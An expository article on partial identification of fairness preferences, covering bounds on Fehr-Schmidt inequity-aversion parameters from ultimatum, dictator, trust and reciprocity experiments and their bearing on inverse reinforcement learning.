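# Partially Identified Fairness Rewards and Robust Decisions

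## Fairness utilities, choice data and the set of rewards that fit them

A fairness utility is a function that scores an outcome by what a person gets and how that compares with what other people get. Economists estimate such functions from choices in small experiments with real money. Machine-learning researchers do much the same in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They watch an agent behave and infer its reward, the function they model it as maximising, often so that a machine can act on it. Economists call this reward a utility.

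Both groups find that different motives can explain the same choices. A person who offers a stranger half of a sum may care about equality, or may only fear that the stranger will reject a lower offer. If both motives would lead to the same offers, observing more offers won't separate them, and the observer is left with a set of rewards that fit. Sometimes this does no harm, because the same action is best under every reward in the set wherever the result will be used. In other cases, the best action differs between rewards, and someone has to choose without knowing which reward is correct.

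### Three games and a utility function

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they split the sum as proposed; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. Across the experiments collected in Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum. If people cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers who foresaw this would offer next to nothing.

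In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to a recipient, who starts with nothing and has no veto. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that gifts tend to cluster at nothing and at half the sum.

In the investment game, also called the trust game, a sender passes any part of an initial sum to a receiver. The experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The transfer multiplier, m, is the number of units that arrive for each unit given up. A dictator game can also include a multiplier. For example, a giver starts with 10 units, and the recipient gets m units for each unit given away. The standard dictator game has m = 1.

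To explain behaviour in games like these, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a utility with two parameters. For two players it reads

u = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0)

The first term is the person's own payoff. The second is a penalty of α for each unit by which the person has less than the other player, and the third is a penalty of β for each unit by which the person has more, so at most one of them is nonzero. If a proposer keeps 8 units out of 10 and the responder accepts the other 2, the proposer's utility is 8 − 6β and the responder's is 2 − 6α. Rejection leaves both with zero, so a responder whose α exceeds one third prefers to reject.

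The parameters can be read as trade-offs between a person's own money and the other player's. With β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With α = 4, a person who is behind will give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other. Fehr and Schmidt require 0 ≤ β < 1 and α ≥ β. They rule out negative values of β even though they believe that some people enjoy being ahead.

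### The ultimatum game as a decision process

IRL requires a model of the situation in which the agent acts, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition function, starting distribution, reward function and discount rate. An ultimatum game seen from the proposer's side is a two-step MDP.

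A proposer has 10 units and may offer 0, 2 or 5 of them. A state describes the current situation, and the starting state is "10 units to divide". An action is a move the agent can make in a state, here one of the three offers. Each offer leads to a new state, such as "offer of 2 on the table", in which the proposer can only wait.

The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which here depends on how responders react to the offer. Suppose they always refuse 0, accept 2 half the time and always accept 5. The second step ends in "accepted" or "rejected", and the process then stays there with no further reward. On that step the proposer receives the Fehr-Schmidt utility of the final split, or zero after a rejection. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. The delay is the same for all three offers, so γ cannot change their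 order, and the numbers below omit it.

A policy gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. The table shows the expected utility of each offer for a selfish proposer (β = 0) and for one who strongly dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6). It also shows what happens when the same person plays a dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the gift. The proposer never has less than the responder, so α does not affect the utilities.

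| Units offered | Ultimatum, β = 0 | Ultimatum, β = 0.6 | Dictator, β = 0 | Dictator, β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the ultimatum game both proposers offer 5. In the dictator game the selfish one keeps everything and the other still gives 5.

Skalse and Abate's definition lets the reward depend on both an action and the state that follows it, which matters for comparisons of this kind. Averaging over the responder's answers would give each offer a single number, but the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under one transition function. For the selfish proposer, the average for an offer of 2 is 4. If the averages 0, 4 and 5 are used as rewards in the dictator game, giving away half has the highest reward, even though a selfish person would want to keep everything.

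### From behaviour back to reward

IRL reverses this calculation. The observer sees a policy, usually knows the transition function, and looks for the reward that produced the policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. The simplest is exact maximisation, which assumes that people always take an action with the highest expected value.

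Suppose a proposer always offers 5 and the observer knows the acceptance rates above. If the proposer maximises utility exactly, offering 5 must be at least as good as offering 2, so 5 ≥ 4 − 3β and therefore β ≥ −1/3. The data rule out only a strong taste for being ahead. Under Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions as well, β can be anything from 0 up to 1, and observing more offers of 5 would not narrow that range.

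People make mistakes, so many IRL methods use a noisy model instead. The Boltzmann-rational model is a common one. Write Q(s, a) for the expected value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of choosing a is then

P(a | s) = exp(λQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and λ measures how sharply choices follow value. Economists reached nearly the same formula by another route. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, economists assume that people maximise exactly but respond in part to passing influences that the observer cannot see, and for one convenient distribution of those influences the choice probabilities take this same exponential form.

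The observer can learn much more about β under the Boltzmann model, where the odds of an offer of 5 against an offer of 2 are exp(λ(1 + 3β)). With λ = 1, the selfish proposer makes the equal offer about 2.7 times as often as the low one, and the proposer with β = 0.6 makes it about 16 times as often. With enough rounds, the observer can infer β exactly from the frequency of low offers. But this extra precision comes from an assumption about the pattern of people's mistakes, and if that assumption is wrong, the observer's estimate of β will be wrong too, however precise it is.

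It also depends on the Fehr-Schmidt form. Without that form, the reward of each offer could be any number. There would then be three unknown rewards, but the frequencies of three offers contain only two free numbers, since they must add up to one. Rawat and Rust give the general version of this count and point out that an observer can always take the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. That reward fits the behaviour perfectly but adds no information about motives beyond what is in the frequencies. A standard remedy is to assume a value for the reward of one action in each state, which they call "far from innocuous". If the assumed value is wrong, the fit stays perfect but predictions for a new setting can fail.

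### Reporting a set

In econometrics, two rewards are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data under the assumed behavioural model, so that no amount of data can distinguish them. The identified set contains every reward, or every parameter value, that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions; IRL researchers also call it the feasible reward set. The reward is point-identified if this set has one element, and partially identified if the set has more than one element but excludes some logical possibilities.

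In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) traces the distinction between this problem and ordinary sampling error to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Koopmans asked what one could conclude from complete knowledge of the probability distribution behind the observations. Anything still unresolved given that knowledge is an identification problem, which a bigger sample will not solve.

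Scattered results on bounds are older still; Ragnar Frisch published bounds on the slope of a regression with measurement error in 1934. But for most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all-or-nothing and added assumptions until the parameter was identified. A coherent body of work on the cases in between developed only in the 1990s, much of it by Manski, and the name "partial identification" became common in the early 2000s.

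Missing data are the simplest example. Suppose 1,000 people enter a giving experiment, 200 drop out before choosing, and 480 of the remaining 800 give something. If nothing is known about the dropouts, the share of givers among all 1,000 is between 48 and 68 per cent. Recruiting a million people with the same dropout rate would not narrow the interval. Researchers usually assume that dropouts resemble everyone else and report 60 per cent. Manski would report the interval first and then show how much each further assumption narrows it. This follows the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

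Many researchers dislike the approach because wide bounds can look useless, and some defend picking the simplest hypothesis that fits. Manski replies that there is no serious basis for thinking simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that advocates of simplicity have not asked whether choosing them leads to good decisions. The proposer who always offers 5 is a fair test of the second objection. The simplest reward that fits this person's choices is plain selfishness, with both penalties set to zero. A machine that adopted this reward and played the dictator game for them would keep all 10 units, even though the data fit a committed egalitarian equally well.

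In reward learning, too, researchers have commonly added constraints until only one reward is left. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues instead follow Manski and describe the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions. They add that a unique reward is often unnecessary.

### When the ambiguity matters

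When the reward is known only to lie within a set, the ambiguity matters for choosing a policy only if different rewards in the set lead to different choices. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a formal test, which compares the rewards that cannot be distinguished using the data with those that do not need to be distinguished for the application.

The same problem arises in econometric work on policy choice. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a policy maker who must decide between a new policy and the status quo. The choice depends on the difference in welfare between the two. When the identified set for that difference contains both positive and negative values, even unlimited data may not reveal which option is better.

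The proposer's case works the same way. Suppose a machine will make offers for this person in the same ultimatum game, with the same responders. The advantage of offering 5 over offering 2 is 1 + 3β, which is positive for every β from 0 up to 1. Every candidate reward therefore favors 5 over 2, and the machine can offer 5 without knowing whether its principal is fair or merely prudent. Now suppose the deployment setting, where the machine will use what it has learned, is the dictator game. The advantage of giving 5 over giving nothing is 10β − 5, which ranges from −5 to almost +5 over the same values of β, so the data from the ultimatum game don't determine which is better.

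### One person's set and differences between people

This ambiguity is different from variation between people. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, some people are selfish, others dislike inequality, and the rules of the game determine which type dominates the outcome. The spread of α and β across a population reflects this variation, while the identified set describes what an observer cannot tell about one person and would exist even if everyone had identical preferences. Learning more about the spread does not settle the identified set, or vice versa. For example, someone who always gives half in the dictator game differs from someone who keeps everything, but half is the best gift for any β above 0.5, so the generous person's β could be anywhere in that range.

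Methods that learn one reward for a whole group can obscure differences between its members. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to an online cooking game in which a player with the easier kitchen could pass onions to a partner, at some cost to the player's own score. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers then trained a separate model on each group, and the rewards they recovered reflected that group's average behaviour. The standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21 respectively, both much larger than the gap between the averages, so a group's average is a poor predictor of how much any one player shares.

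A group's average choice can be one that none of its members made. If half of a group keeps all 10 units in the dictator game and the other half gives away 5, the mean gift is 2.5. Under exact maximisation, a Fehr-Schmidt reward allows a gift of 2.5 only if β = 0.5, and a person with that reward would be indifferent among all gifts from 0 to 5.

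## What bargaining and giving experiments reveal about inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function has two unknown parameters, α for how much a person dislikes having less than others and β for how much they dislike having more. A responder's decisions to accept or reject offers in the ultimatum game give information about α, and a dictator's gift gives information about β. In both games, a choice places the parameter in an interval whose endpoints depend on the options the experimenter provided.

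### Bounds from single choices

A responder who accepts s units out of 10, with s below 5, is left 10 − 2s units behind the proposer. Accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s) and rejecting is worth zero. A responder who maximises exactly therefore accepts if α is below s/(10 − 2s) and rejects if it is above. Someone who rejects 2 has an α of at least 1/3, and if the same person accepts 3, α is at most 3/4. The table gives the interval for α for each lowest acceptable offer, in whole units.

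| Lowest offer accepted | Interval for α |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/8 to 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 to 3/4 |
| 4 | 3/4 to 2 |
| 5 | 2 or more |

The intervals widen as the lowest acceptable offer approaches half, and α has no upper limit for someone who rejects 4. Offers in smaller steps would narrow the intervals. For example, a person who rejects 2.5 as well as 2 must have an α of at least 1/2. Offers above half add no information, because a responder would reject an offer of 6 only if β exceeded 3, and the model requires β to be below 1.

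*Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) describes an experiment by Munier and Zaharia that measured the lowest offers responders in France and Romania would accept. With about $7 at stake, the French minimum averaged 34 to 35 per cent, and a responder with that threshold has an α of about 1.1. The Romanian average was 16 to 20 per cent, which corresponds to an α between 0.24 and 0.33. When the experimenters multiplied the stakes by 50, the French average fell to 28 to 30 per cent, or an α of about 0.7. Fehr-Schmidt utility is linear in money, so the size of the sum should not affect the share a person accepts, and a fixed α for each person cannot produce both French averages.

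In the dictator game, each unit given, up to 5, changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1. If the dictator keeps all 10, the observer therefore learns only that β is between 0 and 1/2, and if the dictator splits equally, only that it is between 1/2 and 1. Neither choice gives information about α, because a dictator never has to end up with less than the recipient.

Suppose one person plays both roles, rejects an offer of 2, accepts 3, and splits equally as a dictator. These choices imply that α is between 1/3 and 3/4 and β is between 1/2 and 1. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that α ≥ β, which this person's choices in the two games do not support. Adding this assumption leaves only the pairs with 1/2 ≤ β ≤ α ≤ 3/4 and removes 85 per cent of the set's area.

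A proposer's offer is harder to interpret because it also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to do. Suppose the proposer is sure that an offer of 5 would be accepted and believes that an offer of 2 would be accepted with probability p. If the proposer prefers to offer 5, β must be at least (8 − 5/p)/6. When p is one half, the acceptance rate used earlier, β can be any value from 0 up. When p is 1, β must be at least 1/2. An observer who does not know p cannot tell which bound applies.

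### The investment game with unknown beliefs

The same problem arises in the investment game, where a sender's decision depends on how much money they expect to get back. Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010), in *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs*, worked out what senders' choices imply under three increasingly strong assumptions about those expectations.

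Their experiment took place at the University of Arizona in 2005, with 38 pairs of players who each started with $6. The sender could invest the whole $6 or nothing, and the experimenters doubled any investment. The receiver could then return any amount, up to $18 after an investment and up to $6 otherwise. Receivers chose an amount for each case before learning what the sender had done. Of the 38 senders, 24 (63 per cent) invested.

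The model gives the sender a weight on income, written here as b, and a social term θ. The paper's own symbol for the income weight is β, but it has nothing to do with the Fehr-Schmidt β. Keeping the money is worth b(6 + r_keep) and investing is worth b·r_invest + θ, where each r is the amount the receiver returns in that case. The social term covers anything a sender likes about investing apart from the money, such as altruism or satisfaction at enlarging the total. Senders compare expected utilities and make random errors, which the model takes to be normally distributed. For a sender with given expectations,

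Pr(invest) = Φ(b(E[r_invest] − E[r_keep] − 6) + θ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The weakest assumption is that expectations respect the rules of the game. The most optimistic sender then expects $18 after investing and nothing otherwise, which makes investing worth $12 more than keeping. For the most pessimistic sender, investing is worth $12 less. Whatever the senders believe,

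Φ(θ − 12b) ≤ Pr(invest) ≤ Φ(θ + 12b)

The observed share of investors is 0.63, which is about Φ(0.336), so θ must be within 12b of 0.336. If senders do not care about money, b is zero and θ is point-identified. The more they care about money, the less their choices reveal about the social term.

The second assumption is that senders expect to get back at least as much when they invest as when they do not. The worst case is now a loss of $6, and the inequalities become

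Φ(θ − 6b) ≤ Pr(invest) ≤ Φ(θ + 12b)

This lowers the upper limit on θ and leaves the lower limit where it was.

The strongest assumption is rational expectations, meaning that every sender correctly anticipates the average return in each case. Even this does not identify the parameters, because it replaces the inequalities with one equation in two unknowns, whose solutions form a line of pairs (b, θ). All senders have the same expectations, so we cannot use variation in expectations to estimate how strongly their choices respond to money.

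Drawing the line requires the two average returns. The 2010 working paper gives them as $0.26 after an investment and $3.66 without one, but these figures must have been swapped. *Flexible Approximation of Subjective Expectations Using Probability Questions* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2007), an earlier paper on the same data, gives the distribution of returns. After an investment, 47.9 per cent of receivers returned between $3 and $9, which alone puts the average above $1.40. Without an investment, 89.6 per cent returned nothing, so the average was at most about $0.62. With the figures switched back, investing cost senders $2.60 on average, and the line is θ = 0.336 + 2.6b.

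### Adding what senders said they believed

The experimenters also asked each sender how many receivers out of 100 they expected to return nothing, and how many they expected to return an amount in each of six ranges. The answers varied a good deal. On average, senders who had kept their money put the chance of getting nothing back from an investment at 48 per cent, and those who had invested put it at 25 per cent. The rational-expectations model lacks this variation. Using the stated beliefs in place of the unknown expectations, Bellemare and colleagues estimated an income weight of 0.117 (standard error 0.065) and a social term of 0.569 (standard error 0.241). The ratio of the second to the first implies that the social side of investing was worth about $4.90 to a typical sender.

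The table shows what each assumption would imply for θ if the income weight were 0.117.

| Assumption about beliefs | θ when b = 0.117 |
| --- | --- |
| Only the rules of the game | −1.07 to 1.74 |
| Investing returns no less | −1.07 to 1.04 |
| Rational expectations | 0.64 |
| Stated beliefs | 0.57 |

The first two assumptions don't determine even the sign of θ. If θ were negative, senders would dislike investing for its own sake and do it for profit. If they all had the same expectations, they would have to expect to gain more than $2.87 from investing. But about four in five investors said they expected to end up with less than if they had kept their money. The case for a positive social term therefore depends on trusting the answers to the belief questions.

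The paper treats point estimates that fall within the bounds as support for those answers. This support is weak because any beliefs that respect the rules produce estimates inside the first region, as the paper acknowledges, and every sender's stated beliefs also satisfied the second assumption. A comparison in the 2007 paper is more persuasive. In it, 46 observers who made no investment decision answered the same questions, and their answers were similar to the senders'. If senders had adjusted their stated beliefs to justify their decisions, the two groups' answers should have differed.

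The sample is also small. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of investors runs from about 48 to 78 per cent, which would move each limit on θ by roughly 0.4 in either direction. But the first interval in the table is 2.8 wide, and a larger sample would not narrow it.

Inequity aversion does not explain a positive θ in this game. A sender who invests and gets back the average $3.66 ends up more than $10 behind the receiver, whereas the two end up almost equal if the sender keeps the money. A sender with Fehr-Schmidt preferences and accurate expectations would lose money by investing and would also suffer from the inequality. The 63 per cent who invested must have had some other motive, expected to get back more than the average, or made a mistake.

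Proposers' stated beliefs can also help separate fairness from caution in ultimatum games. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, asked 377 proposers from a representative Dutch panel how many people out of 100 would accept each possible division of 10 euros. The proposers' average answers differed substantially from the actual acceptance rates. A model that used these answers predicted the proposers' offers better than one that assumed accurate expectations. Its predictions also came very close to the distribution of gifts in a dictator game whose data were not used in the estimation.

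Their utility function did not require the penalty for being behind to be proportional to the gap, and they found that it rises less than proportionally. This affects the intervals for α above, which assume proportionality. Without that assumption, a responder who rejects an offer of 2 units and accepts 3 reveals only that a gap of 6 units feels worse than losing 2, and that a gap of 4 feels no worse than losing 3.

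### Guilt and reciprocity without belief data

The relevant beliefs are harder to elicit for some motives. In one model of guilt, people dislike leaving others with less than they think those others expected. In a model of reciprocity, people return kindness, and judge how kind someone was by what that person meant them to get. Both models depend on second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what another person believes. People who act selfishly may assume that others would do the same and expect it of them, an error psychologists call false consensus. Beliefs and choices would then be correlated even if the beliefs did not influence the choices.

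Bellemare and Sebald (2019), in *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs*, avoided the problem by deriving bounds that use no belief data. In their online experiment with a Danish panel, player A could take a fixed outcome of 45 kroner for A and 30 for B, or let B decide. B could then choose a selfish split of 30 for A and 210 for B, or a generous one of z for A and 150 for B. The experiment used three versions of the game, with z set at 60, 90 or 120, and each version had about 460 B-players.

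Another 442 B-players each faced one of 200 games in which their choice affected only their own payoff. These players could not let anyone down or repay a kindness, so Bellemare and Sebald treated any choice of the smaller sum as an error. Across a wide range of payoff differences, the games show how often people choose an option when only their own money is at stake.

In the three main games, 47.9, 41.3 and 34.5 per cent of B-players chose the selfish split. In the first main game, that split paid them 60 kroner more than the alternative. When only their own money was at stake, people chose an option 47.9 per cent of the time if it paid about 4 kroner less than the alternative. Some other motive, worth about 64 kroner, must therefore have discouraged B-players from choosing the selfish split.

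If that motive was guilt, its strength has a minimum. In the first game, A received 30 kroner from the selfish split and could not have expected more than 60, so A's disappointment was at most 30. B would have to be willing to give up at least 64/30, or 2.14 kroner, to avoid each krone of A's disappointment. The minimum is 1.13 in the second game and 0.79 in the third. There is no maximum, because a B-player who thought A expected only 30 would feel no guilt. Bellemare and Sebald consider these values implausibly high, and only about 3 per cent of B-players gave guilt as their reason in a questionnaire afterwards.

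The bounds for reciprocity are much tighter. In the model, A's kindness is the amount B thinks A expected B to get, minus an "equitable" payoff. This payoff is conventionally set halfway between that amount and the 30 B would have got if A had not let B decide. Once A let B decide, B was certain to get between 150 and 210, so the perceived kindness must be between 60 and 90. B's beliefs can therefore change the estimate of the reciprocity parameter by a factor of at most 1.5. The parameter is between 0.012 and 0.018 in the first game, 0.006 and 0.009 in the second, and 0.004 and 0.007 in the third. The first two intervals do not overlap, so no single value fits both games.

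These bounds depend on the halfway convention. Without it, the upper bounds disappear and the lower bounds fall by half. Bellemare and Sebald conclude that researchers would learn more by studying how people decide what is equitable than by improving measures of beliefs.

The method also assumes that people make errors in the same way in both kinds of game, whatever their motives. To check this, Bellemare and Sebald invited earlier participants back to play the games in which only their own money was at stake. Those who had described themselves as selfish and those who had described themselves as reciprocal made similar errors.

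A harder problem is that each set of bounds attributes all the generosity to one motive, when inequity aversion could also explain it. A B-player with Fehr-Schmidt preferences chooses the generous split if β is above 2/3 in the first game, 1/2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The threshold falls as z rises, so more people should choose generously. More did, but guilt and reciprocity predict the same trend.

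### One distribution chosen from many

Fehr and Schmidt's theory relies on differences between people, so in their 1999 paper they needed a distribution of α and β across the population, not only bounds for a typical player. In the distribution they chose, α is 0, 0.5, 1 or 4, β is 0, 0.25 or 0.6, and 40 per cent of people have the highest β. This distribution was consistent with behaviour in ultimatum games. They then compared its predictions with results from two market games and from public goods games with and without punishment.

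Shaked (2005) attacked the exercise in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, a pamphlet emailed to more than 300 game theorists. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, later used the inequity aversion literature as a case study to argue for higher standards in the field. Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied to an earlier version of that article in *On Inequity Aversion*. Fehr and Schmidt say that Binmore and Shaked accuse them of claiming that ultimatum data identify a unique distribution, and of switching to a different distribution in later papers on contracts.

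The single-choice bounds show why the choice of distribution matters. In the ultimatum game, a proposer with any β above 1/2 offers half, so an equal offer is consistent with 0.55, 0.6 or 0.9. A public goods game can separate 0.55 from the other two. Suppose each unit a player contributes to a common pool pays 0.4 to every member of the group. If everyone else contributes fully, a player who holds back one unit gains 0.6 but loses β in utility from being one unit ahead of the others. Only players with a β of at least 0.6 will contribute. The highest β in the 1999 distribution just meets this condition. Players with a β of 0.55 would not contribute, although that value fits equal offers in the ultimatum game just as well.

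Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed their distribution was unique. They said they had chosen it because it was consistent with the ultimatum evidence, had described the comparison with other games as a crude first test, and did not object to calling the exercise a "parameterization". Eckel and Gintis replied separately, arguing that scepticism is the right response to accepting a theory too early, but not to proposing one for others to test. Binmore and Shaked ended the exchange with a rejoinder in *Experimental Economics*, pointing out that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims.

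Both sides thus accept that many distributions of α and β fit the ultimatum data. How much the other four games add depends on whether other admissible distributions would have led to different predictions. For the market game where several proposers compete for one responder, Fehr and Schmidt proved that the responder gets the whole sum whatever the distribution. The unidentified distribution therefore doesn't matter in this game, but a model of purely selfish players predicts the same result, so the game is not evidence for inequity aversion.

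The public goods game with punishment is a weaker test than it looks, for a different reason. In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt point out that if enough players are willing to cooperate and to punish those who do not, the theory allows any level of contribution from zero to the full endowment. That answers the complaint that they had used results from the version of the experiment with more cooperation, but it also means that the observed level of cooperation could hardly have counted against their theory. In the same reply, they criticise Binmore and Shaked's social-norms explanation on the grounds that a theory consistent with any outcome explains nothing.

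### Measuring preferences without the formula

All the inferences about α and β so far assume that the Fehr-Schmidt formula is correct. An experiment that gives responders more options can test the formula. In *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005) let responders shrink an offer as well as accept or reject it. The two players bargained over ten 25-cent coins. The proposer suggested how to split each coin, and the responder decided how many of the ten to split. Neither player received the remaining coins.

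Under the Fehr-Schmidt model, each coin the players split adds the same amount, positive or negative, to a responder's utility, so the best choice is all ten or none unless the responder is indifferent. But responders chose a number in between in 129 of 480 cases. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that only a quarter of responders had all-or-nothing preferences. If a responder deliberately shrinks offers of different sizes, no value of α fits, and the identified set is empty unless the observer allows for errors. An ordinary ultimatum game could not have shown this, because it only lets responders choose all or nothing.

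Dropping the formula makes the theory harder to test. Andreoni and colleagues note that if preferences can take any convex shape, almost any pattern of responses fits them. They therefore added a testable assumption, that people do not shrink an offer more as it gets closer to the one they like best. Most responders came close to meeting it.

Rudolf Kerschbamer's test, from *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, also does not assume a specific formula, but it involves no bargaining. Subjects choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one, which puts the other person ahead in some choices and behind in the rest. Within each of these two groups of choices, the subject's own payoff from the unequal split rises in steps, and the experimenter records the step at which the subject switches to it.

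Suppose a subject chooses between an equal split of 5 units each and an unequal split that gives the other person 8. If the subject turns down 5.5 for themselves but takes 6, they need between 0.5 and 1 extra units to accept being behind. If the other person would instead get 2, and the subject turns down 6 but takes 7, they need between 1 and 2 extra units to accept being that far ahead. Measuring these amounts assumes only that the subject cares about the two payoffs and prefers more money to less. The amounts can be negative, for instance when someone gives up money so that a person who is already ahead can have more, which Fehr-Schmidt preferences rule out.

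If the Fehr-Schmidt formula holds, the same choices imply that α is between 0.2 and 0.5 and β is between 0.25 and 0.4. A dictator game would have shown only that this subject's β is below 1/2. Without the formula, the test measures the subject's aversion to inequality only at the gaps the experimenter chose, so their aversion at a larger gap remains unknown.

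## Different motives that produce the same fair behaviour

If the Fehr-Schmidt formula is correct, a responder who rejects an offer of 2 units out of 10 has an α above 1/3. But people who do not mind inequality may reject the same offer because they want the proposer to have less or want to punish greed. Each motive has its own utility function, so the identified set for a single rejection contains several kinds of utility function as well as a range of values for α.

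### Four utilities for one rejection

A spiteful person puts a negative weight on the other player's money, whoever is ahead. The simplest version is

u = own − σ·other

If a spiteful responder values an outcome at their own payoff minus σ times the proposer's, accepting 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − 8σ and rejecting is worth zero, so the responder rejects when σ is above 1/4. When the responder is behind, this utility ranks outcomes exactly as the Fehr-Schmidt utility does with α = σ/(1 − σ). The two differ only when the responder is ahead, where spite corresponds to a negative β.

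*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) measures the kindness of an offer as the product of two numbers. The first is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, which is 2 − 8 = −6 if the proposer expected the responder to accept. The second is an intention factor, written here as f, which is 1 if the proposer acted fully on purpose and lower if the proposer had little choice. Reciprocating gives the responder utility equal to a personal weight ρ times the kindness of the offer times the change in the proposer's payoff. Rejecting the offer lowers the proposer's payoff by 8, so it adds ρ × (−6f) × (−8), or 48ρf, to the responder's utility. The responder rejects if this is more than the 2 units they would give up.

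The last candidate is a moral one. People who reason by universalisation ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, add this to the Fehr-Schmidt utility:

u = (1 − κ)·own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0) + κ·copy

Here "copy" is what the person would earn if the other player used the same strategy, and κ is the person's degree of morality, between 0 and 1. People choose before they know their role, so a strategy specifies both how much to offer and the lowest offer to accept.

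Someone who would offer 5 and accept nothing below 3 would never face an offer of 2 from a copy of themselves, so their payoff in that imagined game is the same whether they would accept or reject 2. The copy term therefore drops out of the decision, and accepting is worth 2(1 − κ) − 6α more than rejecting. If α is zero, this is positive and the person accepts. Universalisation permits rejection but gives no reason for it, so explaining the rejection also requires a positive α.

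| Motive | Accepting 2 of 10, minus rejecting | Responder rejects if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inequity aversion | 2 − 6α | α > 1/3 |
| Spite | 2 − 8σ | σ > 1/4 |
| Reciprocity | 2 − 48ρf | ρf > 1/24 |
| Universalisation with a dislike of being behind | 2(1 − κ) − 6α | α > (1 − κ)/3 |

Economists have also proposed other motives, such as anger and frustration. More ordinary ultimatum offers would not help much to tell the motives apart, because a low offer in that game always leaves the responder with less than the proposer and always comes from someone who could have offered more.

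### When the decision-maker is ahead

The obvious way to tell inequity aversion from spite is to look at people who are ahead. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, describes work by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, who found people who reject low ultimatum offers but give nothing as dictators. Capraro treats this as evidence of spite, because people who reject out of dislike for inequality should also give. But a person with a high α and a β of 0.2 would behave the same way. Giving nothing as a dictator only shows that β is below 1/2, and spite requires β below zero. A positive gift is more informative, since a spiteful dictator would never make one.

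Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) used a sharper test in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*. Proposers divided 12 euros. A responder who rejected an offer still received a fixed fraction of it (half in one treatment, a quarter in the other) and could then set the proposer's payoff anywhere from zero to the rest of the 12 euros, at no further cost. Suppose a responder rejects an offer of 4 euros and keeps 2. Someone who dislikes inequality in both directions would also leave the proposer 2. A spiteful responder would leave the proposer nothing, and the standard reciprocity models predict that a reciprocal responder would do the same.

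In 153 pairs, inequity aversion accounted for 16 to 17 per cent of the observations and traditional reciprocity models for 18 to 38 per cent, depending on the treatment. The reciprocity group could include spiteful people, because reciprocity and spite both lead to a payoff of zero for a stingy proposer. Fewer than 10 per cent of observations fitted pure self-interest. Many of the remaining responders varied their punishment, leaving more to proposers who had offered more, but usually not an equal amount. None of the utilities in the table gives a responder a reason to do this.

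### When the proposer had little choice

An experimenter can isolate reciprocity by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing the proposer's alternatives. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, did this with small ultimatum games that always included the offer (8, 2), with the proposer's payoff first. According to the figures that Nicklisch and Wolff cite, 44.4 per cent of responders rejected (8, 2) when the proposer could have chosen (5, 5). The rejection rate was 18 per cent when the proposer had no alternative and 8.9 per cent when the only alternative was (10, 0).

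If responders cared only about payoffs, these rates would be the same, because accepting always yields (8, 2) and rejecting always gives both players zero. If they cared only about intentions, nobody would reject an offer that the proposer could not avoid. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based on either concern alone are inconsistent with the data.

Falk and Fischbacher found a similar pattern when they asked 111 people in Zurich to rate the kindness of divisions of 10 francs on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating of (8, 2) was −71.9 when the proposer could have chosen any whole-number split, −31.5 when there was no alternative, and −9.1 when every alternative was worse. When the only alternative was (2, 8), the rating was −47.7. People apparently did not expect proposers to take the smaller share to be kind. In ultimatum games with few options, Johann Graf Lambsdorff found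 that responders were reluctant to reject offers when the alternative would have been costly to the proposer.

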